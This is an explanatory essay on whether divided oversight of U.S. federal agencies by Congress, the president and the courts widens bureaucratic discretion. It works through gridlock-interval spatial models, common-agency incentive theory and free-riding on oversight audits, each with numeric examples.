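# Agencies with several principals: does divided control by Congress, president and courts widen bureaucratic discretion?

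## Who directs an agency, and three things that "escaping control" can mean

A U.S. federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Trade Commission, carries out the laws Congress passes. Much of that work is making policy. A statute may require an agency to keep the air safe to breathe but leave its officials to decide how much soot to allow. Voters do not elect those officials, so it matters who directs them, and the Constitution does not give any one branch sole control. The president heads the executive branch. Congress writes the statutes and approves funding, its committees question officials, and courts can overturn agency actions. These overseers often want different things. Some political scientists think their disagreements leave agencies free to follow their own preferences. Others think that rival overseers keep agencies in check, or that the rivalry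 only moves power from one overseer to another.

### Principals and agents

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. A principal is a person or body with authority to direct, reward, punish or overrule an agent, the person or organisation that does the delegated work. The principal must also be able to take back the authority it delegates. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, treats a grant of authority that nobody can revoke as abdication rather than delegation.

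Principals delegate to agents who have time or expertise that they lack, and the same expertise makes the agents hard to supervise. Some of the difficulty is hidden information, meaning things the agent knows and the principal does not. The rest is hidden action, meaning things the agent does out of the principal's sight. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, puts both into one equation:

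D = θ − ξ

Here D is the total cost of a project, which everyone can see, θ is what the project would cost without any special effort, which only the agency knows, and ξ is the savings that the agency's effort produces. Suppose a network of air monitors costs $10 million. Legislators who see only that total can't tell whether the agency worked hard to cut $4 million from a $14 million project or made no effort to save money on a $10 million one.

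An agent can exploit this ignorance through drift or slack, which Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) distinguish in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*. Drift is movement of policy away from what the principals wanted and towards what the agent prefers, as when an agency sets a stricter pollution limit than Congress intended. Slack is effort or care that the agent withholds, as when an agency sets the intended limit but bases it on a careless study. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, instead use "slack" for both, and divide it into slippage (policy) and shirking (effort).

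Discretion is the range of choices an agent can make without breaking the law or provoking an overseer to overrule it. Principals grant some discretion deliberately, and some exists because their control is imperfect. Hawkins and colleagues use "discretion" only for the deliberate grant and call the range of choices that remains once controls are in place "autonomy". Under either definition, an agency with wide discretion may do exactly what its principals would have chosen, so a finding that divided control widens discretion does not show that policy has drifted.

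TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* gives the standard remedies, which are to monitor the agent's conduct or to tie rewards to results the principal can observe. Both become more complicated when several principals monitor and reward the same agent.

### Several principals, or one principal with many members

In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) gave the name "common agency" to a situation in which several principals separately try to influence one agent. In their example, several levels of government tax the same firm. Each wants revenue and also wants to change how the firm behaves, perhaps by making it discharge less waste. The firm responds to the sum of all the taxes, so each government can offset what another has done. An agency head who weighs a committee's threats against a president's approval is in much the same position.

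A collective principal is several people who must agree on one instruction before they can direct the agent. Shareholders may disagree about their company's purpose, but as Bernheim and Whinston point out, company procedures guarantee a single decision about the managers' pay, so an analyst can treat the shareholders as one principal. Common agency therefore arises from the principals' separate powers to act, not from their disagreement.

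Tierney shows what can happen when a collective principal deadlocks. In 1991 the United Nations Security Council created UNSCOM, a body of weapons inspectors for Iraq. New orders to the inspectors needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. In 1995 UNSCOM set up a unit to look for concealed weapons activity, although Russia objected, and in 1998 it refused to soften inspections that Russia and France thought too aggressive. Neither government could give it an order alone, and the Council could not agree on one. The French and Russian representatives saw the inspectors as defiant, but on Tierney's reading the inspectors were carrying out their 1991 instructions.

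Hawkins and colleagues, a group that includes Tierney, describe UN inspectors in Iraq differently. They say the inspectors had a good deal of discretion over where to look but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they at least show that formal voting rules alone do not determine how much pressure an agent feels.

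An American agency faces both arrangements at once. Congress acts as a collective principal when it legislates, but its committees can also act on their own. The president and Congress are separate principals, and Tierney notes that neither needs the other's consent to monitor, reward or sanction an agency. Hawkins and colleagues count as principals only those who can both grant authority and revoke it, which excludes courts, interest groups and the press. This definition usefully separates those who direct an agency from those who only lobby it. But a judge who can void a rule limits an agency's choices as surely as a legislature that can forbid it, so any assessment of an agency's discretion should include courts among its overseers.

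### What each overseer can do

Some ways of controlling an agency require several principals to agree. A statute can create an agency, change its powers or dictate the content of a rule, but the House and the Senate must both pass it, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning an agency's rule, though the president can still veto the result. Funding also requires a statute, and Gailmard observes that a legislature can offer an agency only one budget, however many committees would like to use it as a threat. Refusing money is easier than granting it, since annual funds lapse unless both chambers vote for more. The president normally needs the Senate's consent to appoint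 the head of an agency.

A single principal can use other tools alone. The president can remove most senior officials, and a Supreme Court ruling extended this power to members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The president can also direct agencies by executive order, within statutory limits. Under such orders, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews major proposed rules. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson explain that this office has no formal veto but can return a draft for more work and, in practice, delay it indefinitely.

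A congressional committee can call a hearing and demand documents without approval from the rest of Congress. Much oversight is less formal. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) counts ordinary contact between legislators' staff and agency officials as oversight. Gailmard, drawing on earlier studies of administrators, argues that officials work hard to avoid even a public scolding, because embarrassment makes it harder to manage their own staff and damages their dealings with other agencies.

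Committees can rely on others to find some of an agency's faults. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations, from "fire alarms", in which legislators respond to complaints from citizens and organised groups. The yearly budget hearings are an example of a police patrol. An example of a fire alarm came in 2014, when journalists and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals, and Congress then investigated and legislated.

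A court can act without the consent of Congress or the president, but only after somebody sues. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, judges can set aside a rule they find "arbitrary and capricious". They cannot write a replacement or change the agency's budget. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson write that courts seldom order an agency to act, and that when they do, the agency almost always has wide latitude in how it complies.

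Most of the powers an overseer can use alone are powers to stop, delay or punish an agency. Giving an agency lasting instructions usually requires a statute, and therefore agreement. The president is the main exception, because he or she can direct agencies by removing officials and issuing executive orders, though only within existing law and only until a successor reverses course.

### Three outcomes under one name

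Writers who say that an agency has "escaped" its overseers may mean that the agency got the policy it prefers, that one overseer gained influence at another's expense, or that nobody was directing the agency. A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. An agency sets the limit on an air pollutant, currently 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Its career staff want 8, the majority in both chambers of Congress wants 10, and the president wants 6.

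Suppose first that the agency issues a limit of 8. The president would veto a bill that raised the limit to 10, and Congress would reject a bill that lowered it to 6. The limit therefore lies inside what theorists call the gridlock interval, the set of policies that no new statute can replace because any change would make someone whose consent is required worse off. Neither side thinks a difference of two micrograms is worth a fight over the agency's leadership or budget. The staff therefore get the policy they prefer, which is escape in the strict sense.

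Now suppose the president dismisses the head of the agency and installs an acting head who sets the limit at 6. Congress is further from what it wanted than before, and the staff, who wanted 8, did not get their way either. Influence has passed from Congress to the president, and the agency's own officials have less say than they had. A researcher who compared the new limit only with the wishes of Congress would wrongly conclude that the agency had escaped control.

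In a case of paralysis, the agency proposes a limit of 8, but a House committee summons the agency's head and demands a new study of the costs. The White House review office returns the draft and asks for a stricter one. When the agency finally issues a rule, a court sets it aside because the agency explained its reasoning poorly. Six years later the limit is still 12. The staff, Congress and the president would all have preferred 10 to keeping 12, but each held out for its own number. In another version, the limit drops to 6 under one president and rises to 10 under the next, and factory owners cannot tell which equipment to buy.

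Real cases are harder to sort, mainly because researchers seldom know what an agency's staff want. If the staff in the example had also wanted 6, a limit of 6 would fit strict escape and presidential control equally well. A convincing study therefore needs evidence of the staff's preferences that doesn't come from the decision being explained, such as earlier drafts or surveys of officials. Researchers can also look at what happens when one overseer changes and the staff do not. If the limit changes with each new president, that suggests presidential control. Paralysis shows up as delays and reversals, which a count of finished rules will miss. It can also coincide with escape, because if the staff had been content with 12 all along, six years of obstruction would have given them what they wanted. None of these comparisons measures slack, since officials can be diligent or careless under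 any of the three.

### Where the thesis came from, and what its rivals hold

The thesis that agencies escape control when their overseers are divided combines two ideas. The first is that officials can choose a policy that no coalition of overseers will unite to overturn, and the second is that they can use one overseer's protection when another opposes them. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a text for law students, raises the question of whether agencies can play their principals off against each other and so avoid any real oversight.

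It grew out of an argument over who controls the bureaucracy. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen had modelled the agency as a monopolist that dominates a passive legislature. During the 1980s a school of political scientists turned this round and argued for "congressional dominance": legislators got most of what they wanted from agencies, even when they seemed to be paying little attention, because they controlled the rewards and could wait for the fire alarms. That picture left little room for presidents and judges. Gailmard traces the claim that conflict among several principals causes drift to two later works, a 1987 article by McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, and a 1996 model by Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott that brought presidential power, congressional power and legal constraints together under the title *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*

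Gailmard argues that control weakens even when the overseers agree about policy, because each is tempted to leave the work of monitoring to the others. Defenders of divided control expect it to strengthen oversight, because rival overseers have reason to expose what their competitors would overlook or hide. Other scholars suspect that spreading an agency's oversight across many congressional committees weakens Congress to the benefit of the president, not the agency. Supporters of the unitary executive, the constitutional view that all executive power belongs to the president, hold that an agency answers to voters only if one elected official can command everyone in it.

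## The view that agencies are free where their overseers cannot agree

An agency can change policy on its own, but its overseers have to act together to reverse the change by statute. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, political scientists and economists used this difference to work out how far an agency can go before Congress and the president unite against it. Their "spatial" models place policies along a line and assume that each person prefers policies closer to his or her favourite, the "ideal point".

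Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast set out much of the reasoning in articles published in 1987 and 1989. Under the joint name McNollgast, they later summed up the main point in *The Political Economy of Law*: an agency is safe from new legislation if it keeps one "veto player" content, meaning an actor whose consent is required to change policy. Hammond and Knott (1996) developed this into a general model in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*. Kim (2005) works through the model step by step in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, a dissertation Hammond supervised.

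### How the model works

The agency moves first and sets a policy. The House, the Senate and the president can replace it by statute, but only if all three prefer the new policy. Everyone knows which policy the others most prefer, and the agency knows what its policy will achieve. Each chamber counts as a single person, usually its median member.

Let L be the lowest ideal point among the veto players and U the highest. If the agency sets a policy below L, all of them want to raise it, and if it sets one above U, all of them want to lower it. The range from L to U is the gridlock interval, and a policy inside it stays. An agency whose own ideal point is A therefore does best by choosing:

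- L, if A is below L
- A, if A lies between L and U
- U, if A is above U

Hammond and Knott proposed measuring an agency's autonomy by the size of this set of safe policies. Kim points out that they assumed Congress had already given the agency broad legal authority, and asked only how much of it the agency could use without being reversed. They also left out hidden information, which they regarded as the other main source of bureaucratic autonomy, because including it would have forced them to drop some of the institutions from the model.

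### An agency that wants 60

Suppose a scale runs from 0, no regulation at all, to 100, the strictest possible. The House wants 30, the Senate 45 and the president 70, and assume for now that Congress cannot override a veto. The gridlock interval then runs from 30 to 70. An agency that wants 60 can set 60 and keep it, because the president would veto any lower number and neither chamber would pass a higher one. Even if all three had agreed on 50 in the original statute, they could not now return to it, because the president prefers 60 to 50.

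If a new president wants 40, the interval shrinks to 30 to 45, and the agency sets 45. If it set 50 instead, the Senate, the House and the new president would all prefer anything between 40 and 50. A new statute could then move the policy to just above 40, which is worse for the agency than 45.

The agency's staff wanted 60 throughout, yet the policy fell by 15 points when the presidency changed hands. Kim concludes from such results that an agency can be both responsive and autonomous. Elected officials determine where the interval lies, and how much choice the agency has within it depends on how much they disagree. Hammond and Knott also treat control as shared, writing that "the president, House, and Senate collectively control the bureaucracy".

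A wider interval does not help every agency. If the president moved from 70 to 90, an agency that wanted 60 would still set 60, while one that wanted 85 could set 85 instead of 70. Kim extends this to agencies whose officials disagree among themselves, such as a workplace safety agency with many inspectors. In a simulation, Kim gradually lowered the top of the interval for four imaginary agencies, ranging from one whose officials' views were spread evenly along the scale to one whose officials mostly favoured strict rules. This reduced the variety of decisions most in the evenly spread agency. In the strict agency, most officials were already at or near the upper limit, so lowering it mainly made their decisions more lenient.

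Some theorists object that the model takes the agency's ideal point as given. Randall Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast argued in 1989 that an agency's choices reflect the wishes of the politicians who appointed its head. If a president at 70 and a Senate at 45 settle on a nominee who wants 60, the agency's 60 is their compromise, and its apparent freedom reflects control they exercised when they made the appointment. As Kim notes, the three theorists also accepted that politicians can misjudge a nominee, who can then have an independent effect on policy. The objection is weaker for career staff, whom presidents do not choose afresh.

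### Committees that keep the gate

Many bills never reach a vote because a committee declines to send them to the full chamber. Gary Miller and Hammond examined how this affects the model in their 1990 article *Committees and the Core of the Constitution*. In the example, adding a committee that wants 80 and can block bills widens the original interval to 30 to 80. An agency that wants 60 still sets 60, but the committee would now protect that policy even if the president changed sides. An agency that wants 75 can now set 75. A committee that wanted 50 would not widen the interval, because 50 already lies between the House and the president.

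John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan showed in 1990 that a committee's power to block depends on what its colleagues would do to a bill. Suppose there is no president and only one chamber, whose median member wants a policy of 30 and whose committee wants 45. The agency sets a policy, the committee decides whether to send out a bill, and the full chamber can amend that bill as it likes. If the agency sets 60, the committee knows that the chamber would amend any bill to 30, which is as far from 45 as 60 is. The committee therefore gains nothing by sending out a bill, and the policy stays at 60, although the committee and the chamber would both have preferred 45.

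Wikisum's *Congressional influence on administrative agencies*, a set of student notes on an earlier chapter by Ferejohn and Shipan, makes the same point that an agency may have little fear of legislation when its own committee is likely to be sympathetic. The agency loses this protection if the chamber's position lies between the committee's and its own. Wikisum's *Regulatory regimes, agency actions and the conditional nature of political influence* summarises a later model by Shipan that covers this case. With the committee at 20, the chamber at 30 and the agency at 60, the committee willingly sends out a bill, the chamber amends it to 30, and the agency ends up there.

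The size of the interval therefore depends on who holds a veto. Kim compares several views that political scientists hold about Congress. If floor majorities make the decisions, the veto players are the president and the median member of each chamber. If committees control their own subjects, the relevant committee in each chamber is also a veto player, which makes five. In a third view, party leaders have the decisive role. Each view can produce a different interval for the same agency in the same year, so a researcher who chooses the wrong set of veto players will misjudge how much discretion the agency had.

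### Overriding a veto, and the filibuster

Whether Congress can override a veto depends on the last member needed to reach two-thirds in each chamber, whom Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, calls the override pivot. When Congress wants to lower a policy, the pivot is the member two-thirds of the way up a ranking of the chamber from the member who wants the lowest number to the one who wants the highest.

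Suppose this member wants 50 in the House and 58 in the Senate, and the president still wants 70. If the policy is above 58, two-thirds of both chambers would rather have 58, and the president cannot stop them. The interval now runs from 30 to 58 rather than to 70, so the agency that wanted 60 sets 58. If it set 60, Congress could enact a figure just above 56, because the Senate's override pivot would prefer any policy between 56 and 60 to 60. The bottom of the interval stays at 30, since nobody can raise a policy above 30 without the House.

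Congress's power to override a veto makes no difference if more than a third of either chamber wants strict regulation as much as the president does. A president whose party holds many seats can usually count on such a group. In *The Core of the Constitution*, on which Hammond later built, Hammond and Miller (1987) showed that two chambers and a veto tend to keep policy stable and that the override power undermines this stability. They still expected policy to be stable in most cases.

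The filibuster helps the agency, because a minority of senators can block most bills by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. In the earlier case, the president wanted 40 and the agency had to settle for 45, the median senator's position. If the sixtieth senator, counting up from the lowest preferred position, wants 52, Congress cannot bring the policy below 52, so the agency can set it there. A newly issued rule lacks this protection while the Congressional Review Act's fast procedure remains open, because that procedure bars filibusters. Simple majorities in Congress can then cancel the rule with the president's signature, but they cannot use the procedure to write a different one.

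### What a court adds

Courts enter the model in two ways. In the simpler one, a judge reads the statute as permitting only certain policies. In the original example, if a court holds that the statute allows any policy from 20 to 50, the agency, which wants 60, sets 50. The president would sign a law permitting 60, but neither chamber would pass it, so the same gridlock that stops Congress from correcting the agency also keeps the court's limit in place.

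A court acts only when somebody sues, so the limit it sets on an agency is not quite firm. McNollgast show how an agency can take account of the cost of a challenge. Suppose an industry group wants the policy at 50 or below, but would sue only if that lowered the policy by more than 4 points, because a smaller change would not be worth the cost. The agency can then set the policy at 54 and expect no suit. This leeway comes from the cost of enforcement and would exist even if Congress and the president agreed about everything.

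Judges may also have their own policy views, and McNollgast apply the same reasoning to them. If a court wants 35 and can find a reading of the statute that supports it, its decision will stand because 35 lies between the House's 30 and the president's 70. A court that imposed 20 would fail, since all three elected bodies would prefer something higher and could legislate. Divided government therefore gives both agencies and judges more freedom, but a judge who rules after the agency has acted can take away what the agency gained.

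McNollgast illustrate the point with William Eskridge's account of civil rights law. In the 1970s the Supreme Court, under the conservative Chief Justice Warren Burger, read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to allow some forms of affirmative action. Eskridge argues that a more liberal Congress would otherwise have passed a stronger law. In his account, the justices expanded rights modestly, but enough to satisfy the senators whose votes were needed to end a filibuster, and those senators then had no reason to support a new bill. His explanation fits the model well, but the outcome is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a majority of the justices thought their reading was right.

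For forty years after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's view. Under *Chevron*, the agency in the example could choose 50 if the ambiguous statute could reasonably support anything from 20 to 50. If a judge now finds that the best reading is 35, the agency must set 35, and gridlock prevents Congress and the president from changing that number. The agency can still choose from a range only where the best reading is that Congress left the choice to the agency, and judges decide the limits of that range.

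### Legislators who see it coming

Members of Congress can work out the interval as well as an agency can, and they have a reason to act before the agency does. McNollgast argue that this is why so much of administrative law is about procedure. A divided government may be unable to correct an agency once it has moved, so the coalition that passes a statute tries to set in advance how the agency will decide and whom it must hear.

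One of McNollgast's examples is the burden of proof. Federal drug law requires a company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as first written, required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. When the evidence is uncertain, the side that must prove its case usually loses, so these rules tended to keep new drugs off the market and let new chemicals onto it. Congress had settled much of the outcome without choosing a policy for any particular drug or chemical, which McNollgast call "deck-stacking". Deck-stacking limits an agency even when the House and the president later disagree, because courts can enforce the procedure without a new law.

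It is less clear whether divided governments write more detailed statutes, and Kim sets out two opposing predictions. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued in 1999 that a Congress at odds with the president will write more detailed laws and so leave agencies less to decide. On Kim's reading, a 2002 book by John Huber and Shipan predicts the opposite, because a president will veto a bill that ties the agency too tightly to Congress's wishes, and two chambers that disagree will struggle to agree on details. If Epstein and O'Halloran are right, the conditions that protect an agency from reversal also lead Congress to give it less authority. For example, an agency whose statute specifies a number has little room to choose another, even when the gridlock interval is wide.

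### Where the protection fails

The example has only one dimension, the strictness of the rule. Real regulations combine several choices, and the combination may be unsafe even when each choice looks safe on its own. Suppose the parties also care how much time firms have to comply, measured from 0 (immediately) to 100 (many years). The House wants 30 on strictness and 20 on time, the Senate 45 and 80, and the president 70 and 20. On a chart with strictness along the bottom and time up the side, the safe policies are those inside the triangle that joins these three points. A policy of 60 on strictness and 40 on time is inside the triangle. Raising time to 70 puts the policy outside, although both numbers still lie between the lowest and highest that the veto players want. The House, the Senate and the president would all prefer about 51 and 66, and they can pass a law to get it.

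A second dimension causes a deeper difficulty inside each chamber. With one dimension, the median member's favourite policy beats every alternative in a majority vote, but with two or more, usually no policy does. For example, three legislators might be choosing among plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, so whatever the chamber adopts, some majority wants to replace it. It then makes no sense to say that "the House wants 30", and the agency may have no policy that is safe from every possible coalition.

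Two chambers make this problem less severe, because a majority in one cannot act without a majority in the other. Miller, Hammond and Kile (1996) explain in *Bicameralism and the Core* that, in theory, a two-chamber legislature is much more likely than a single chamber to have a set of policies that no alternative can defeat. Where no such set exists, an agency's security depends on practical matters such as who controls the timetable and whether legislators think the subject is worth their time.

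Uncertainty makes agencies more cautious than the model suggests. In the earlier example where the president wants 40, an agency that believes the Senate wants 45, but is not sure, sets policy at 45. If the Senate actually wants 40, all three overseers want a lower number, and a new statute could bring the policy down almost to 35. The agency can protect itself by setting 40, but it gives up 5 points that it could have kept if its first estimate was right. The more an agency dislikes being reversed, the more of the interval it will leave unused. Uncertainty can also help the agency, since politicians may not know what it wants or what its policy will do, which is the subject of incentive models.

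The most serious problem is that the gridlock interval measures protection only against new statutes, not against tools an overseer can use alone. If a president who wants 70 replaces an official who chose 60 with one who chooses 70, Congress cannot reverse the new choice either, because 70 is also inside the interval. McNollgast make a similar point about executive orders, which they think are most useful to presidents when Congress is too divided to respond.

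Control over spending gives Congress a comparable advantage. A president can veto spending that seems too high, but as McNollgast point out, a veto cannot make Congress spend more than it wants to. Legislators can also add a line to a spending bill that bars an agency from using any funds to enforce a particular rule, and a president who objects would have to veto the whole bill. In the original example, the House cannot repeal the agency's limit of 60 without the president's signature, but it can refuse to pay for the inspectors who would enforce the limit, and firms would soon notice the lack of inspections.

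## The view that several overseers weaken one another even when they agree

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to reward people whose work is hard to observe, predicts that an agency will work less hard for several principals than for one, even when they all want the same project done well. Its models deal mainly with slack rather than drift. On the gridlock account, overseers who agree have little drift to fear. If the House, the Senate and the president all want the same policy, the gridlock interval shrinks to a single point, and an agency that sets any other policy can expect a new statute to reverse it.

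### When separate overseers do as well as one

Bernheim and Whinston distinguish "delegated" common agency, as when several manufacturers choose to sell through the same broker, from "intrinsic" common agency, where the principals have power over the agent whether or not it chose to serve them. Federal agencies are of the intrinsic kind, because an agency head cannot accept the president's direction and decline that of Congress.

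In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal offers a reward that depends on a result everyone can see, and the agent then takes an action that the principals cannot see. The agent cares only about the total reward. Bernheim and Whinston proved that, whatever action the agent takes, the combined rewards bring it about at the lowest possible cost. Otherwise, any one principal could cancel out the others' offers and substitute a cheaper total.

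Separate principals may get the wrong work, however. They are sure to do as well as a united group only if the united group would lose nothing from being unable to observe the agent's action. This holds if the agent does not mind risk, does not care which action it takes, or most prefers the action that is best for the principals jointly. An agency whose scientists already want to do the careful study that every overseer wants comes close to meeting the last condition. Outside these cases, separate rewards generally produce a worse action than joint ones. When the unobserved action is effort, each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of inducing it, so the agent usually does too little.

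This result depends on the agent's action being hidden. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman 1997) showed that principals with complete information can reach an efficient action even when each makes its own offer.

### How four overseers halve the incentive

In *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996), Dixit used common agency to explain why public agencies seldom tie rewards closely to results. In *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure* (1999), Bentz traces the two-principal version of the argument to an unpublished 1988 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

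Suppose an agency's output is its effort e plus random noise with variance s. If the output is a measured fall in soot, for example, the noise might come from the wind. Effort costs the agency c × e²/2, and r measures how much it dislikes risk. The overseers give it a fixed sum plus b for each unit of output, where b is the strength of the incentive. For a committee, the "reward" may be praise or an easy hearing rather than money. The arrangement is worth this much to the agency:

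fixed sum + be − ce²/2 − rsb²/2

The last term is the amount the agency would give up to avoid the risk. The agency increases its effort until the marginal cost equals the marginal reward, which gives e = b/c.

Let the principals' values for a unit of output add up to 1. If they act jointly, the fixed sum only moves money between them and the agency, so they choose b to maximise the total gain:

e − ce²/2 − rsb²/2

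Putting b/c in place of e and setting the derivative to zero gives:

b = 1/(1 + rcs)

Now let n principals act separately. Principal i values a unit of output at vᵢ and offers bᵢ for it, taking the other offers as given. It can recover any gain to the agency by lowering its own fixed payment, so it maximises its own gain and the agency's together:

(vᵢ + b − bᵢ)e − ce²/2 − rsb²/2

The term b − bᵢ is what the other principals pay the agency for each unit. The best choice satisfies:

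vᵢ − bᵢ = rcs × b

Each principal therefore offers less than output is worth to it, and the shortfall depends on the total risk the agency bears. Adding up the n equations gives 1 − b = nrcs × b, or:

b = 1/(1 + nrcs)

If rcs is 0.5, principals acting jointly set an incentive of 2/3, while four acting separately set incentives that total 1/3. With equal stakes, each of the four values a unit of output at 1/4 but offers 1/12, which is 1/6 less. A principal that raised its offer would have to compensate the agency for all the extra risk, while much of the extra output would benefit the other three. In Dixit's version of the result, n principals have the same effect as one principal whose agent is n times as averse to risk, because n multiplies r in the formula.

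Effort also halves in this example, but the total gain to the principals and the agency falls by only a quarter, because the agency is spared some effort and risk. The agency is no better off, since its fixed payment adjusts until the job is only just worth taking, as it would under a single principal.

The loss depends heavily on rcs. When rcs is 0.05, four separate principals lower the incentive only from 0.95 to 0.83. Extra overseers should therefore do little harm where results are easy to measure, as in processing routine benefit claims, and more where luck and outside events make performance harder to judge.

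The derivation assumes that rewards rise in a straight line with output. Bentz sets out Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 justification for this. If an agent faces the same choice many times and sees the results as it goes, the best scheme can simply pay for the number of successes. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives another justification, which covers several principals. If they know only the average result of each level of effort, they can replace any set of contracts with straight-line ones that improve every principal's worst case. Zuo assumes that the agent does not mind risk, though, so this result supports the straight-line rewards but not the claim that principals weaken one another, which depends on risk aversion.

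Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, cites the relatively flat wages of most public employees as evidence for the theory. The paper also discusses another explanation for flat pay, which applies even under a single employer. Strong rewards for work that is easy to count lead staff to neglect work that is hard to count. An inspector who earned a bonus for every visit, for example, would hurry through the visits. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare agencies that do similar work under different numbers of overseers.

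### When the overseers want different work done

Suppose the agency both inspects factories and issues permits. One committee values only the inspections and the other only the permits, but each can see the results of both. Each committee rewards the task it values. Dixit showed that each committee also gains by insuring the agency against poor results on the other task, and may even reward the agency for them. This insurance reduces the agency's risk, so the agency will accept less from the committee that provides it.

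If the two tasks are unrelated and rcs is 0.5 for each, the same formula implies that the inspections committee offers 3/4 for each unit of inspection output and the permits committee takes back 1/4. This leaves the agency with a total incentive of 1/2, compared with the 2/3 that the two committees would have set together. The incentive for permits falls in the same way. In practice, the permits committee might be lenient with an agency that had neglected its inspections as long as the permits arrived on time.

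The result changes if each committee can see only its own task. Bentz reports that separate control then does no extra harm when the tasks are unrelated. If the tasks compete for the same staff hours, the committees offer stronger incentives than they would jointly choose, because each must draw staff away from the other's work. If work on one task makes the other easier, they offer weaker incentives than they would jointly choose. Several overseers therefore do not always produce weak incentives, but congressional oversight is largely on the public record, so the case in which every committee sees all the tasks is closer to how Congress works.

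Sinclair-Desgagné proposes a remedy in which one principal reviews its task only when the other task has gone well. For example, the inspections committee rewards the agency for its inspections every year, while the permits committee reviews permits only in years when the inspections meet a set standard. The permits committee makes the review generous enough for the agency to want it, but penalises poor permit work. The agency then has a reason to do both jobs well, because it needs good inspections to get the review and good permit work to benefit from it. The committees must agree beforehand on who reviews what. The scheme also works only if the agent's aversion to risk falls quickly as it grows richer, which is hard to check for a government agency.

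The models so far are mainly about rewards, but overseers also punish. Dutta, Levine and Modica model both in *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't* and find that principals never do worse by punishing than by rewarding, and sometimes do better. In their main example, two principals compete for influence over the agent, and they compete more aggressively the more alike they are. This finding does not apply directly to committees that share a goal, but it suggests that similar overseers can still be harsh.

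*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng 2026) rules out payments, so principals can influence the agent only by limiting its choices. Each principal controls a separate part of the outcome, and the agent cares about the sum of the parts. In one kind of equilibrium, one principal offers a short list of broad regimes and the other leaves the agent free within each regime. Feng compares this to a federal regulator that sets the framework while state agencies adapt it locally. The agent has a good deal of discretion in this equilibrium, but only because each principal does best by allowing it, given what the other offers.

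### Leaving the audit to the other committee

Gailmard asks what happens when overseers must spend resources to find out what an agency is doing. Gailmard assumes that two legislative principals both value the same project, to isolate the effect of the number of principals. For instance, a customs programme to check imported food could please both an agriculture committee worried about crops and an intelligence committee worried about terrorism. Only the agency knows what the project would cost without a special effort to save money.

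Each committee first decides whether to pay for an audit, which may reveal that underlying cost. Both committees learn of any finding. Gailmard bases this assumption on the political scientist Joel Aberbach's observation that committees keep track of one another's oversight. Each committee then separately offers the agency rewards, and the agency decides how hard to work at saving money.

If the audits fail, or if nobody buys one, the committees must set rewards without knowing the underlying cost. A generous reward for savings on an expensive project tempts an agency with a cheap project to pass it off as expensive. An uninformed principal therefore asks for less effort than it would if it knew the truth. When the committees together bear the project's whole cost, Gailmard's condition for the agency's effort ξ is:

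e′(ξ) = 1 − k × e″(ξ) × F(θ)/f(θ)

Here e′ is the cost to the agency of saving one more dollar, and e″ is how fast that cost rises. F(θ) is the chance that the underlying cost is θ or less, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. The number k is 0 if the committees know the underlying cost, 1 if they do not know it but act jointly, and 2 if they do not know it and act separately. As in the linear case, each principal acting separately makes the full deduction.

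Suppose a project's underlying cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 million to $10.4 million and is actually $10.3 million. If the effort of saving $ξ million costs the agency $ξ²/2 million, the agency saves $1 million when the committees know the underlying cost, $700,000 when they don't know it and act jointly, and $400,000 when they don't know it and act separately. Gailmard adds that separate principals will also abandon some projects that a single principal would carry out.

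A successful audit restores the full $1 million of savings, even when the committees go on making separate offers. Both committees therefore value the information, but each would like the other to pay for it. Suppose it is worth 10 to each committee, and an audit costs 4 and succeeds half the time. The first audit is worth 5 to each committee, so one of them will buy it. A second audit helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. It is worth 2.5 to each committee, so neither will pay 4 for it, even though it is worth 5 to the two together. They are left with a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth, when a second audit would have raised it to 75 per cent.

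Free-riding in oversight occurs only at certain prices. With the same value and success rate, the outcomes are:

| Cost of one audit | Audits the committees buy | Audits that would serve them best jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | None | 1 |
| More than 10 | None | None |

For example, if an audit costs 6, neither committee buys it, even though it would be worth 10 on average to the two of them together, and 20 if it succeeded.

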